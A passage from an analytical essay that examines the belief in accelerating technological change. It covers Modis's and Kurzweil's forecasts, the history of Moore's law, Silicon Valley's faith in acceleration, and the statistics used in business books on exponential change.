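His latest revision shows how much depends on such choices. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a new milestone, ten years ahead of his forecast. He now uses 14 milestones since the domestication of fire, derived from 128 events, 25 of which ChatGPT suggested and he checked. The curve still peaks at about the present, and the next milestone moves to 2050–2052. Modis regards this as broad confirmation. But someone who believes in acceleration would also have predicted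 that the milestone would arrive early, and Modis himself says the six most recent milestones largely determine the shape of the curve. If an equally important one arrived by 2030, the gap after AI would be at most seven years instead of the 27 or more that he expects, and the peak would move.

Modis himself wrote in 2012 that forgetting alone would be enough to explain the exponential pattern in such lists. He now answers that people do not forget milestones of the highest importance, and that his result depends mainly on the period since the Renaissance, which historians know well. This reply is reasonable for the printing press, but it does less to show that people today can judge whether the internet and AI are milestones of the same importance.

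His more general objection is that exponential growth in nature always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. For US oil production, Moore's law and world population, he looked for the point at which growth begins to affect society seriously. In each case he placed it at 7–13% of the eventual ceiling, which leaves room for at most a fourteenfold rise, and he thought that was far too little for a singularity.

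However, the ceiling is hard to find in advance. Modis judged that US internet use had already reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, and that use in the European Union would not rise much above 67%. Both later passed 90%. He had allowed that a new S-curve might begin after about a decade of slow growth, but Kurzweil explains growth beyond a supposed limit in the same way. Modis's ceiling for world population also depends on the period he fits. His curve for the years since 1900 levels off during this century, while his curve for the last two thousand years has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, some 200 times the present population.

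Kurzweil agrees that exponential trends must eventually become S-curves. According to Modis, he replies that this will happen only after the singularity and so makes no practical difference. The two men therefore disagree about how high the limit is. Kurzweil has physical calculations to support a high limit for computing, and Modis is right that many other things have lower limits, but neither has an estimate for technology as a whole.

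### Allen and Greaves: the complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves objected in their 2011 article *The Singularity Isn't Near* that faster hardware would not produce human-level AI without the right software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists the three ways they saw to get that software: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045.

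For the first route, they described a "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) includes a passage explaining that the more neuroscientists learn about the brain, the more variation they find and the harder the next step becomes. Better brain scans would not solve this. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes an example in which a programmer with a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy still could not simulate its flight without knowing how the parts work together. Kurzweil's model leaves out this diminishing return, in which data about the brain could grow exponentially while understanding grew slowly.

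In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and did not seem to have read the book. His main argument about the brain's complexity, which he had already used against Kelly, is that the genome is small enough to fit easily on an ordinary computer, so the brain's basic design cannot contain more information than the genome does. He concluded that most of the brain's detail must come from repeating a few patterns and from learning.

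The genome argument shows that the recipe for a brain is short, but not that it is easy to understand, since even a short computer program can behave in ways its author cannot predict. The recipe also leaves out the body and the years of experience that a brain needs to develop. Allen and Greaves therefore had the stronger argument about neuroscience, but neuroscience turned out not to be the obstacle. Developers have made most of the progress in AI since 2011 by training artificial neural networks on huge amounts of data, without a detailed theory of the brain. This was closest to the third route, building from scratch. It also depended on cheap computing, which Kurzweil had emphasised. His 2001 essay had listed training large neural networks among the possible methods, though he preferred to copy the brain.

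### Kurzweil's prediction record

Kurzweil has often cited his forecasting record as support for the law. In 2010 he reviewed his earlier predictions and judged 86% of them correct, but independent estimates were much lower, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*. The gap could arise without dishonesty, because many of the predictions use vague words such as "common" and "routinely", which Kurzweil, remembering what he meant, could read more generously than a stranger would. The percentage also gives a safe prediction about smaller computers the same weight as a bold one about human lifespans.

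The 1999 book makes separate predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, so readers can check some of them. For 2009 it predicts computers the size of a tablet or smaller, and smartphones fit that description. The predictions for 2019 did much worse. The book expected computers to be largely invisible by then and to project most images straight onto the retina. It also expected life expectancy to exceed 100, but in the United States it was about 79.

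Kurzweil did best where a forecast followed from smaller and cheaper electronics, and worst where it also required progress in medicine or a change in people's habits. His law treats all of these as parts of one accelerating process, but they did not change at the same pace. His forecast for 2029 depends more on electronics than his life expectancy forecast did, which counts in its favour. But it also requires machines to match people at everything, including physical work, where cheaper computing removes only some of the obstacles.

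## How did the belief become common in Silicon Valley?

Before Kurzweil gave believers a theory, Silicon Valley already had an example of exponential progress in its chip industry. Chipmakers kept to a forecast of steady doubling for decades, partly because they organised their work around it. Journalists, investors and founders then extended the pattern from chips to technology in general.

### A forecast that became a target

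Moore's 1965 forecast was about costs. In a history of Moore's law, Mollick (2006) explains that putting more components on a chip lowers each one's share of the manufacturing cost but raises the chance that a defect ruins the whole chip. In any given year, therefore, a certain number of components per chip makes each component cheapest. Moore plotted five points, saw that this number was doubling every year and predicted that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. Heinze (2018) notes that the forecast covered only ten years. According to the Computer History Museum's *Moore’s “Law” prevails for 50 years*, Moore wanted to encourage customers to design their new computers around the most advanced chips.

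In 1975, Moore predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years by about 1980, after a new type of memory chip reached the market. Natural radiation disrupted those chips, and growth slowed almost at once. Mollick argues that the law looked accurate in its first twenty years because it was really several laws that replaced one another. Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, also made the record look smoother than it was. In two widely read articles in 1977, he reprinted Moore's graph, which included no chips from 1965 to 1968 because none came close to the limit Moore wanted to show. Noyce presented it as a graph of chips in general, so his readers saw unbroken growth.

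Moore told Mollick that he doubted anyone was planning a business around Moore's law in 1975. Mollick credits Japanese competition with forcing chipmakers to keep up with the law's pace. Between 1976 and 1979, Japan's government put about a quarter of a billion dollars into joint research by five electronics companies. Japanese firms then brought a new generation of memory chips to market almost two years before most of their American rivals. Whoever sold a new chip first could raise production quickly and cut prices, so slower firms lost the market. Moving too fast was also risky. The American firms were late because they had tried techniques intended for the following generation. From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months.

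In the 1990s, the Semiconductor Industry Association turned this pace into a roadmap that set out for suppliers what performance chipmakers would need and by when. Kevin Kelly's 2009 Technium essay, *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, quotes Moore's explanation that everyone in the industry knew a firm that left the curve would fall behind, "so it sort of drives itself". Carver Mead, the engineer who named the law, said it was about what people allow themselves to believe is possible. Mody's *The Long Arm of Moore's Law* treats the law as a self-fulfilling prophecy that required enormous investments of money and people. Intel's web page *Moore's Law* describes it as a projection that depends on continued innovation, not as a scientific law.

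However, belief cannot be the whole explanation. Kelly points out that the density of magnetic storage began to grow exponentially in 1956, almost a decade before Moore's article. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves showing an exponential fall in the cost of reading DNA, reviewers told him they knew of no evidence for it, so the fall could not have come from people working to meet a known target.

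Money and competition can still change the speed of such a trend. IBM set the pace of improvement in hard disks for 35 years, increasing their density by about 25% a year, which was enough to protect its profits. When smaller competitors began to improve faster, IBM raised its target to 60%, and by the late 1990s density was growing by more than 100% a year. Most plausibly, physics made rapid progress possible in chips and disks, and shared expectations helped determine how quickly companies achieved it.

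### Can belief speed up technology in general?

Chipmakers could coordinate because they shared a measure of progress, a manufacturing method and suppliers, and because customers were waiting for each new generation of chips. Technology as a whole has none of these, and no association sets a common schedule for improving houses, medicines and aircraft.

Kelly found that all the examples he collected of lasting exponential progress involved making things smaller. A smaller transistor is faster and cheaper and uses less power, so engineers rarely have to give up one benefit to get another. Machines that move people or heavy goods are harder to improve this way because they need more energy as they get bigger or faster. Moore joked that if airliners had improved as much as Intel's chips, one would cost $500 and circle the earth in 20 minutes, but would be the size of a shoebox. Kelly concluded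 that most technical progress is not exponential, citing the hardness of steel and the fuel economy of car engines.

Kelly's best example of a curve that predicted correctly outside computing is a US Air Force study from 1953. Analysts plotted the speed records of aircraft since the Wright brothers and found that the trend would reach orbital speed within four years. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, as the trend predicted. But Sputnik went up on a rocket designed as a long-range missile, so it did not continue the trend in aircraft. An IBM researcher whom Kelly quotes pointed out that aircraft performance grew exponentially only until aircraft reached the speed of sound.

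AI resembles the chip industry more than housing or aviation does, because a few companies compete on shared tests and buy similar equipment. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This is plausible as a claim about investment, since a company that expects a rival to build AGI has a strong reason to spend heavily on building it first. But spending cannot guarantee that anyone will succeed. The chip industry also expected Moore's new memory chips to work out, and they failed for a reason that belief could not change.

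### From *Wired* to the AI companies

Dave Karpf, a scholar of media and politics, traced the wider belief by reading every back issue of *Wired*, a technology magazine launched in 1993. In *Silicon Valley is the Church of Moore's Law* (2023), he finds the belief in the magazine's opening pages, which compared the social changes of the digital revolution to the discovery of fire. In 1997 *Wired* published "The Long Boom", a scenario in which a cluster of scientific breakthroughs between 1980 and 2020 would lead to worldwide prosperity. People in the industry began to speak of "internet time", meaning that a company had to keep up with an ever faster pace or fall behind. The journalist John Markoff later called Moore's law Silicon Valley's "defining principle".

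The writer George Gilder predicted that telecommunications would have its own version of Moore's law. Karpf's claim that Gilder was wrong is too harsh when applied to costs. Larry Roberts, who helped design the early internet, calculated that the cost of carrying data had halved every 79 months until about 1993 and every 12 months after that, thanks to fibre optics and deregulation.

In the 1990s, people could see rapid progress in their own homes. *Wired* reviewed $6,000 laptops and $8,000 flat-screen televisions, and a reader who waited a couple of years could buy something better for half the price. The desktop computer that Karpf took to university in 1997 could barely run the version of Windows that came out four years later. Anyone who worked with computers in those years had good reason to expect fast change to continue, at least in computing.

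In the following decade, believers set up organisations devoted to the idea. The Singularity Institute held the first of its annual Singularity Summits at Stanford University in 2006. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008, which opened the next year at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley. Despite its name, it mainly offered short programmes for entrepreneurs and executives on how to profit from fast-improving technologies. Business books took the same message to a larger audience. Google hired Kurzweil in 2012 to work on machine learning and language. The appointment brought him prestige, but it does not show that the company accepted his forecast for 2045.

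Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, applied the idea to the whole economy in his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything". He called the coming AI revolution "unstoppable" and asked readers to imagine decades in which housing, education, food and clothing halved in price every two years. At that rate, a $400,000 house would cost about $400 after twenty years. AI could make designing a house almost free, and robots might eventually do the same for labour, but the buyer would still need land and materials. Altman thought AI could make prices fall this way, but the history of chips is not evidence that it can.

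Altman also argued from history that technological progress follows an exponential curve. He compared the present with the world 15, 150, 1,500 and 15,000 years ago, before smartphones, combustion engines, industrial machines and agriculture. One of Karpf's readers noticed that these dates fit a hyperbola instead. The gaps between them are 13,500, 1,350 and 135 years, so the next would be 13.5 years, then 1.35, and so on. These remaining gaps add up to 15 years, which implies an infinite number of breakthroughs before the essay was published. As with Kurzweil's chart of milestones, the series converges on the present because Altman counted backwards from it. Karpf adds that 15 years was a convenient choice, since Altman would have had few advances to cite from the last ten.

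In October 2023 the venture investor Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which calls for people to speed up technology to ensure the law of accelerating returns comes true. This is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's theory, in which acceleration comes from the way evolutionary processes work. If regulators or pessimists could stop acceleration, as Andreessen fears, it depends on political choices. His version of the law is closer to the chip industry's roadmap, a goal that people reach only if they keep working towards it.

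### Is faith in acceleration the core of the ideology?

Karpf argues that faith in technological acceleration is the most essential part of Silicon Valley's ideology, and that several other attitudes follow from it. If technology drives history, founders and investors matter more than legislators. If new companies will soon replace existing institutions, the old rules no longer apply, and a company's growth matters more than its profit. And if abundance is coming for everyone, there is little need to worry about inequality.

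Karpf presents this as an alternative to a well-known earlier account. In their 1995 essay "The Californian Ideology", the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron described a mixture of free-market economics, 1960s counterculture and technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society rather than the reverse. They also observed that this outlook overlooked how much the industry owed to public money. The two accounts overlap, since determinism implies that politics cannot do much about technology. But determinism is compatible with slow change that gives governments plenty of time to adapt. Karpf's account adds a belief in constant acceleration, which leads people to think that governments will always be too late.

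However, believing in acceleration does not lead to one kind of politics. In a 2021 essay, Altman proposed an annual tax on large companies and private land, with the proceeds going to every adult citizen. Some of the people most convinced that superintelligence is near want governments to restrict AI research for that reason. People who believe in acceleration think that the stakes are high and time is short, but they need other values to decide what to do. Barbrook and Cameron's account therefore better explains why so many technologists drew free-market conclusions.

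Karpf also thinks the belief is out of date. He once held it, but gave it up in 2018 when he first read through *Wired* and realised that the internet had changed little in five years. He lists the inventions that were supposed to start a new era after 2013, including 3D printing, Google Glass, cryptocurrency and the metaverse. He also compares two forty-year periods and sees no increase in the rate of innovation. The car, the radio and the first commercial airlines arrived between 1900 and 1940, and the personal computer, the web and the smartphone between 1980 and 2020.

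Karpf's article drew 53 comments, several of which identified real weaknesses. One reader complained that he never defined what would make an era special, so nobody could check his comparison between periods. Another replied that streaming music and ride-hailing apps had changed daily life more since 2010 than the earlier, faster improvements in hardware had. A third called it an odd moment to declare that innovation had slowed, since large arrays of fast chips had just made a new kind of AI possible. AI's progress since then supports this last objection, at least for that field.

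The most basic criticism was that Karpf argued against the belief without examining how it works as a belief. The reader who made it considered Moore's law a fairly benign ideology because it implies that the future will differ from the past, so nobody can claim to possess eternal truths and force them on others. Another reader answered that expecting technology to solve every problem gives people an excuse to neglect the climate and oppose consumer protection. Both effects are possible, but neither reader offered evidence of how the belief affects what people do.

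### How widespread is the belief?

Most of the evidence that the belief is received wisdom comes from texts by prominent people. Karpf relies on one magazine, a few books and an essay by Altman. Fisher and Severini, who study the wider debate about AI, rely mainly on published arguments by well-known authors. Influential founders, investors and writers have expressed the belief in public for thirty years, but these texts don't show what share of founders or investors hold it, let alone engineers. People who write manifestos are probably more committed to big ideas than colleagues who don't.

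Nick Bostrom's influential book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew on surveys of when AI experts expected human-level machine intelligence to arrive. These surveys don't measure belief in accelerating change, because a researcher can expect human-level AI by a given date without thinking that technology in general is speeding up. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31% of those invited to the more recent survey replied, and that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who conducted it. They suspect that ideas about the singularity had already shaped many of the answers. Their suspicion is reasonable, but they infer it from how the respondents were chosen and do not test it.

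Specialists' opinions have also changed. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher sympathetic to Kurzweil, wrote in 2007 that the vast majority of AI researchers in universities and industry remained deeply sceptical of such optimism. In 2024 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the US Congress that scientists and engineers at large technology companies treated AGI as an entirely serious goal, while outsiders often dismissed it as science fiction or marketing.

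"Silicon Valley" also covers several industries. A commenter on Karpf's article who worked in semiconductors said that this kind of talk was more typical of venture capitalists and software start-ups. He wrote that chip engineers spend their time and money working against physical limits, and that cloud computing companies have to wait for permits to build data centres. He also noted that the region has large pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies. If he is right, the belief is weakest among the chip engineers whose work inspired it. Moore himself made fun of careless extrapolation in a 1975 speech by projecting that silicon wafers would be nearly two metres across by 2000; they reached 30 centimetres.

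### Dissent from inside

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and was an early investor in Facebook, has argued since about 2011 that technology has stagnated in most fields outside computing. His best-known complaint is that people wanted flying cars and got 140 characters, the length limit of a Twitter post at the time. Thiel also gave money to the Singularity Institute and spoke at its summits. Someone can think that progress in transport and energy has stalled and still expect AI to transform the world. But his argument does challenge the claim that all technology accelerates together. A commenter on Karpf's article made the same point, writing that his kitchen was much the same as in 1973 apart from a microwave oven, while his computer had opened up an entirely new world.

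Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, objected on different grounds. In a 2000 *Wired* article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", he warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could destroy humanity, and proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous kinds of work. Joy accepted that computing power would keep growing rapidly, and expected computers to be a million times more powerful by 2030, but he rejected the assumption that the outcome would be good. According to another of Karpf's readers, the article was a shock because of Joy's standing in the industry.

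The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, criticised the technical argument in an essay that same year. He thought software was not improving along with hardware and in some ways was getting worse. Vinge and Allen later had similar doubts. Lanier's point still holds for many ordinary programs, but the success of large neural networks has weakened it in AI.

Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has also been critical, calling the inevitable rise of superhuman AI a myth based on misperceptions, as Long Now's *The AI Cargo Cult* reports. *Moore's Law*, on the website of Edge, a salon for scientists and technologists, describes the law as a mere conjecture that has become the usual model for complex progress, and proposes retiring it before chips reach their technological limits.

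### Why people believe it, and whether that matters

The simplest explanation is that the belief is profitable. A start-up without profits is worth more if investors think its growth will continue for years, and a company that sells AI benefits when customers think they cannot wait. One commenter told Karpf that the utopian talk in *Wired* was mainly window-dressing for an industry that wanted to build monopolies and sell shares. Another thought that most technology leaders were sincere, judging by what they posted in unguarded moments. Leaders can be both self-interested and sincere, since people more easily believe ideas that make them money.

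Betting on the trend was also good advice for some businesses. A programmer quoted the database pioneer Jim Gray's rule of finding something expensive whose price would soon collapse and building a business that used a lot of it. The rule works for computing and storage, but the programmer noted that it does not explain companies such as Uber, whose plans depended more on driving out competitors than on cheaper chips.

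Karpf also emphasises survivorship bias. Young founders who got rich in the 1990s became the investors and commentators of the following decades, and their success seemed to prove them right about the future. The founders of hundreds of failed Silicon Valley companies were equally confident, but few people ask for their views.

The belief may also have spread because it is politically useful. In the 1990s, technologists told Congress that it could not regulate the internet because it was changing too quickly to understand. Karpf calls this argument self-serving but admits that the technologists "kind of had a point". The argument is weaker when products change slowly, and rapid change can also be a reason for governments to regulate early, since they will not be able to catch up later.

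Other writers compare the belief to religion. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec and Kurzweil follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which believers leave a flawed world for a perfect one and receive new bodies. The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn sees similarities with the ideas of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who thought evolution was leading humanity towards a final union with God. Kurzweil has encouraged such comparisons by calling the singularity humanity's destiny and answering "Not yet" when an interviewer asked whether God exists. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two critics of the AI industry, trace this kind of optimism to an ideology they consider friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics.

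These comparisons may explain the emotional appeal of the singularity and why some people accept it so readily, but they do not show that it is false. Someone who hopes to live forever can still be right about the price of computing, and a forecast that resembles a prophecy still has to be tested like any other. People on every side explain beliefs about AI by motive or temperament. Andreessen dismissed those who warn about AI as naive ideologues or opportunists who would profit from regulation. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, attributed his own fear of it partly to being "mildly depressed". Such explanations cannot settle whether a belief is true, because the same reasoning would make both optimists and pessimists wrong.

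How much weight a belief's popularity deserves depends partly on how people came to hold it. If a thousand investors agreed that technology was accelerating, their agreement would carry some weight if each had studied the evidence, but it adds little to the original arguments if most of them picked up the idea from the same magazines and conferences and gained by repeating it.

Fisher and Severini argue that the disagreement about AI's future is mostly not technical. They divide the participants into transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil and Altman consider the change inevitable, while weak ones such as Bostrom consider it likely. Weak sceptics such as Modis also forecast the distant future but prefer different curves. Strong sceptics doubt that anyone can make useful forecasts that far ahead. To take a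 position, a person has to decide whether machines can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether new ideas will keep overcoming obstacles to progress. Fisher and Severini think that science cannot prove the answers and that people rely instead on metaphors and their views of history.

This explains why experts who know the same facts about AI can disagree so strongly about its future. It also fits the history of the belief, in which people who knew a great deal about chips drew conclusions about civilisation. But Fisher and Severini go too far if they mean that evidence cannot help settle the disagreement. Nobody can prove today that progress will continue for another fifty years, but we can use prices, productivity and the cost of new discoveries to measure whether it has been speeding up so far. People should change their view of history if those measurements contradict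 it.

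## What do business books say about exponential change, and is it true?

Business books brought Kurzweil's ideas to managers. Between 2012 and 2021, at least six well-known titles said that technology changes exponentially and that companies and governments must keep up. The books disagree about what "exponential" means, and they often cite figures that seem to support the claim but don't.

### What the authors mean by "exponential"

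In *Abundance* (2012), Peter Diamandis and the journalist Steven Kotler follow Kurzweil in treating anything that handles information as exponential. MIRI collected the relevant passages. On page 57, Diamandis and Kotler list eight "exponentially growing fields", including robotics, nanomaterials and medicine. On page 190, they say nearly all of medicine is "on an exponential trajectory" because it has become a branch of information technology. This does not follow, because a hospital can digitise all its records while the cost of nursing a patient stays the same.

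*Bold* (2015) describes a "deceptive" early stage of exponential growth, in which a digital camera that doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 megapixels still looks useless. This is true of some successful technologies, but technologies that will never succeed also look useless at this stage, so the idea does not help a manager choose between them.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee are more selective about which technologies they call exponential in *The Second Machine Age* (2014). They write that batteries have not improved exponentially because they are "essentially chemical devices, not digital ones" (p. 52). Azeem Azhar, an investor and newsletter writer, includes batteries among his exponential technologies. Both claims could be right, because the first is about performance and the second is about price.

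Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, writes in the introduction to *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016) that this revolution, unlike earlier ones, is moving at an exponential rather than a linear pace. Brynjolfsson and McAfee reject that contrast, arguing that the steam engine also improved exponentially, but so slowly that its efficiency doubled only three or four times. Production could grow much faster. According to *Technology Feels Like It’s Accelerating*, an article from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, US factories made 4,192 motor vehicles in 1900 and 3.6 million in 1923, which is growth of 34% a year.

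Thomas Friedman, a *New York Times* columnist, named the second chapter of *Thank You for Being Late* (2016) "What the Hell Happened in 2007?" and treats that year, when the iPhone appeared, as a turning point. He reproduces a sketch by Astro Teller, the head of Google's research lab X, in which a steepening line for technology crosses a nearly straight line for human adaptability. Nobody has a common unit for measuring the two, so the sketch cannot establish whether or when they cross.

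Salim Ismail, the first executive director of Singularity University, wrote *Exponential Organizations* (2014) with Michael Malone and Yuri van Geest. They defined such an organisation as one whose impact or output is at least ten times larger than that of its peers, thanks to new ways of organising that use accelerating technologies. This is a ratio at one moment, not a growth rate, so a firm that was ten times as productive as its rivals and never improved again would qualify. *What's an ExO?* (2023), from OpenExO, the organisation that promotes Ismail's method, acknowledges that "10x" loses its meaning once competitors adopt the method too. Its new definition still requires a tenfold advantage, but only over firms that have not adopted the method.

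### Azhar's threshold of 10% a year

Azhar gives the most exact definition in *The Exponential Age* (2021), published in Britain as *Exponential*. He counts a technology as exponential if its price-performance improves by more than 10% every year. According to Charter, a newsletter about work, the book also requires the improvement to last several decades. Azhar applies the label to four broad fields: computing, energy, biology and manufacturing.

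A technology that improves by 10% a year takes a little over seven years to double and becomes 17 times better in 30 years. Azhar told Malik (2021) that chips had improved by 40–45% a year for decades, a rate that makes them between 24,000 and 69,000 times better in 30 years. His category includes technologies whose improvement over that period differs by a factor of more than a thousand. He has also made a stronger claim about the four fields, telling DLD News that costs in every one fall by at least about 20% a year, which would mean an 800-fold improvement in 30 years.

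Azhar's threshold is about how fast a technology improves, while the mathematical definition requires a constant rate. A technology that improved by exactly 9% a year for a century would become about 5,500 times better and still not meet his threshold. One whose annual improvement had dropped from 50% to 11% would meet it, even though its improvement was slowing. Taken literally, "every year" also excludes hard disks, whose prices rose after floods destroyed factories in Thailand in 2011.

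In an *Author Talks* interview with Narisetti, Azhar described the exponential age as the point at which people feel technology improve within a business cycle, not just over decades. In five years, a technology improves by 61% at his minimum rate of 10% a year, and more than fivefold at 40% a year. A company would be wise to plan differently for the two. But this advice is about particular technologies and doesn't show that technology as a whole is accelerating.

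### The second half of the chessboard

The books most often illustrate exponential growth with a story about the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. All 64 squares need 2⁶⁴ − 1 grains, or about 18 billion billion. The first 32 need only about 4.3 billion, roughly 100 tonnes. In *Race Against The Machine*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2012) credited Kurzweil with the observation that the emperor can supply the rice for the first half of the board but gets into trouble in the second. They suggested that computing had entered its second half, and offered Google's self-driving car, IBM's quiz-winning program Watson and machine translation as early examples of what to expect.

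McAfee's lecture *The Second Machine Age* shows the calculation on one slide as 1958 + 32 × 1.5 = 2006. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis began tracking information technology as a category of investment in 1958, and 1.5 years is the popular doubling time for Moore's law. There is no special reason to use either number. A new category in the national accounts did not change what computers could do, and Moore's own doubling time from 1975 was two years.

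Kurzweil used a different starting point. In a 1995 speech published as *Turing's Prophecy* (Kurzweil, 2001), he counted about 32 doublings since the relay computers of the early 1940s and concluded that the first half of the chessboard had just ended. In the same speech, he said that computing had doubled every 18 months since the machines used in the 1890 census. Counting from 1890, the second half would have begun in 1938, and the board would have been full by 1986.

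| Start of the count | Doubling time | "Second half" begins |
|---|---|---|
| 1890, US census machines | 18 months | 1938 |
| Early 1940s, relay computers | about 20 months | 1995 |
| 1958, investment category | 18 months | 2006 |
| 1958, investment category | 2 years | 2022 |
| 1965, Moore's first article | 2 years | 2029 |

The midpoint of the chessboard has no mathematical meaning either, because an exponential series has no special point. The thirty-third square holds more than all the earlier squares combined, but so does the fifth. The midpoint comes after square 32 only because a chessboard has 64 squares. On the 100-square board used for international draughts, McAfee's calculation would put the start of the second half in 2033.

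The absolute gains do become enormous, and that part of the story is sound. The thirty-third square alone needs more rice than the whole first half. But the emperor's trouble begins when he runs out of rice, and that point depends on the size of his harvest. Today's world harvest, about 500 million tonnes, would run out on the fifty-fifth square. Similarly, a computer needs different amounts of power to interpret a camera image and to translate speech. Steady doubling will take computers past many such thresholds, but the thresholds are spread along the whole curve.

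Computing power also needs the right software. InfoQ's *Book Review* points out that Brynjolfsson and McAfee did not mention neural networks, which explain much of the sudden progress in AI. They were right to expect more surprises from computing, but were sometimes early. They wrote in 2012 that the challenge of automatic driving on populated roads had "largely been met", but Waymo did not open a driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area.

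### Fifty million users

Many presentations on accelerating change include the claim that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million users, television 13 and the internet four. The US Department of Commerce gave these figures in a 1998 report, *The Emerging Digital Economy*, drawing on research by the bank Morgan Stanley. In *Is the world speeding up?*, Pack dismisses as mythical a later version that compares radio with the iPod, and adds that population growth makes recent user counts look more impressive.

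The 38-year figure for radio depends on the starting date. According to ITIF, the share of US households with a radio rose from 10% in 1925 to 68% in 1935. If it rose steadily, it reached about 40% by 1930, which is close to 50 million people. Regular broadcasting had begun only ten years earlier, so getting 38 years means counting from the first wireless experiments in the 1890s. The internet's four years start when it opened to the public. Counting from its first experimental links in 1969 would give more than 25 years.

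Business writers now make the same comparison for AI. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated in early 2023 that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users two months after its launch. The investment firm BOND used similar comparisons in a May 2025 report on AI trends. Its lead author, Mary Meeker, had helped write Morgan Stanley's internet reports in the 1990s. ChatGPT grew extraordinarily fast, but it was a free website for people who already owned a computer or a phone, while radio listeners had to buy a set. The comparison shows how quickly companies can now distribute software, but it is little evidence of how quickly AI itself is improving.

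### Are households adopting technology faster?

Adoption curves are better evidence because they measure shares of the population. The investment firm Baillie Gifford (2021) reports in an article on Azhar's book that the telephone and the car each took more than 50 years to reach 75% of Americans. Mobile phones and the internet took 25 years, and smartphones took less than ten.

The list leaves out radio and television. Half of American homes had a television eight years after it went on sale, so the fastest adoption in the 1950s was not much slower than in the 2010s. The telephone needed wires and the car needed roads, while smartphones could use existing mobile networks and replaced phones people already carried. ITIF adds that most Americans had low incomes when the telephone was new, so few could have bought one.

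ITIF also lists products that spread slowly. Home robots went on sale in 2002, Fitbit exercise trackers in 2007 and consumer 3D printers in 2010, and none were in close to half of American homes about a decade later. Some of its other examples are poor. It includes biometrics among the technologies that were not widely used after twenty years, although millions of people were already unlocking their phones with a fingerprint. ITIF has a reason to play down acceleration, since it fears that talk of unprecedented change encourages people to oppose new technology.

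The broadest study supports the business books on this point. In "An Exploration of Technology Diffusion" (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn examined the spread of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. However, many of the countries were poor, and delays can shrink because trade and communication improve, even if invention doesn't speed up. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that delays in poor countries had moved closer to those in rich ones, while the gap in how intensively people used the technologies had widened.

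### Company lifespans and "3,000 times the impact"

Business writers often say that companies now die younger. They usually cite Innosight, a consultancy, which reported in 2012 that companies' average time in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had fallen from 61 years in 1958 to 18 years. The index has included 500 companies only since 1957, so Innosight must have estimated the 61 years from how few companies were leaving it. In a 2016 update, Innosight started from 33 years in 1965, which makes the decline look much smaller.

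A company can also leave an index without going out of business. OpenExO's *Being an Exponential Organization* (2022) reports that 23 of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, left that list between 2014 and 2021. Competitors or private equity firms bought twelve of them, and the other eleven fell below the revenue needed to stay. At about three departures a year, the average stay is roughly 30 years. OpenExO gives no figure for an earlier period, so we can't tell from its data whether turnover has increased.

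"The creed of speed", a 2015 briefing in *The Economist*, examined the wider claim using various measures of the pace of American business. A few showed acceleration, but many did not.

The McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, has claimed that change is happening ten times faster than in the Industrial Revolution and at 300 times the scale, with "roughly 3,000 times the impact". The factor of ten probably comes from its 2012 work on cities, which found that Britain took 154 years to double its output per person, while China took 12 and India 16. These figures measure economic growth, and countries that industrialise late can grow faster because they can buy machines that others have already invented. The larger scale mainly reflects the number of people involved. Multiplying speed by population doesn't measure technological change, because the same machine spreading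 at the same speed would have far more "impact" in China than in Switzerland.

### Did companies that followed the advice do better?

OpenExO has tried to show that companies that follow Ismail's model outperform those that don't. In early 2015, leaders of its own community used a 21-question survey to score how closely each Fortune 100 company matched the model. OpenExO then compared the ten highest scorers with the ten lowest over the years 2014–2021. It reported that the top ten had "40x higher shareholder returns" and "2.6x better revenue growth". A journal article on the same study, *How exponential organizations outcompete(d) their traditional counterparts (in the past eight years)?*, repeats both figures.

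The figure of 40 comes from dividing one annual growth rate by another. The combined market value of the top ten grew by 24.0% a year, and that of the bottom ten by 0.6%. Every $100 of market value became about $530 in the top ten and $105 in the bottom ten, which is a ratio of five. If the bottom ten had grown by 0.1% a year, the same growth in the top ten would have counted as 240 times better. For revenue, OpenExO instead compared how much total revenue had risen by the end. Dividing the annual growth rates would have given 93.

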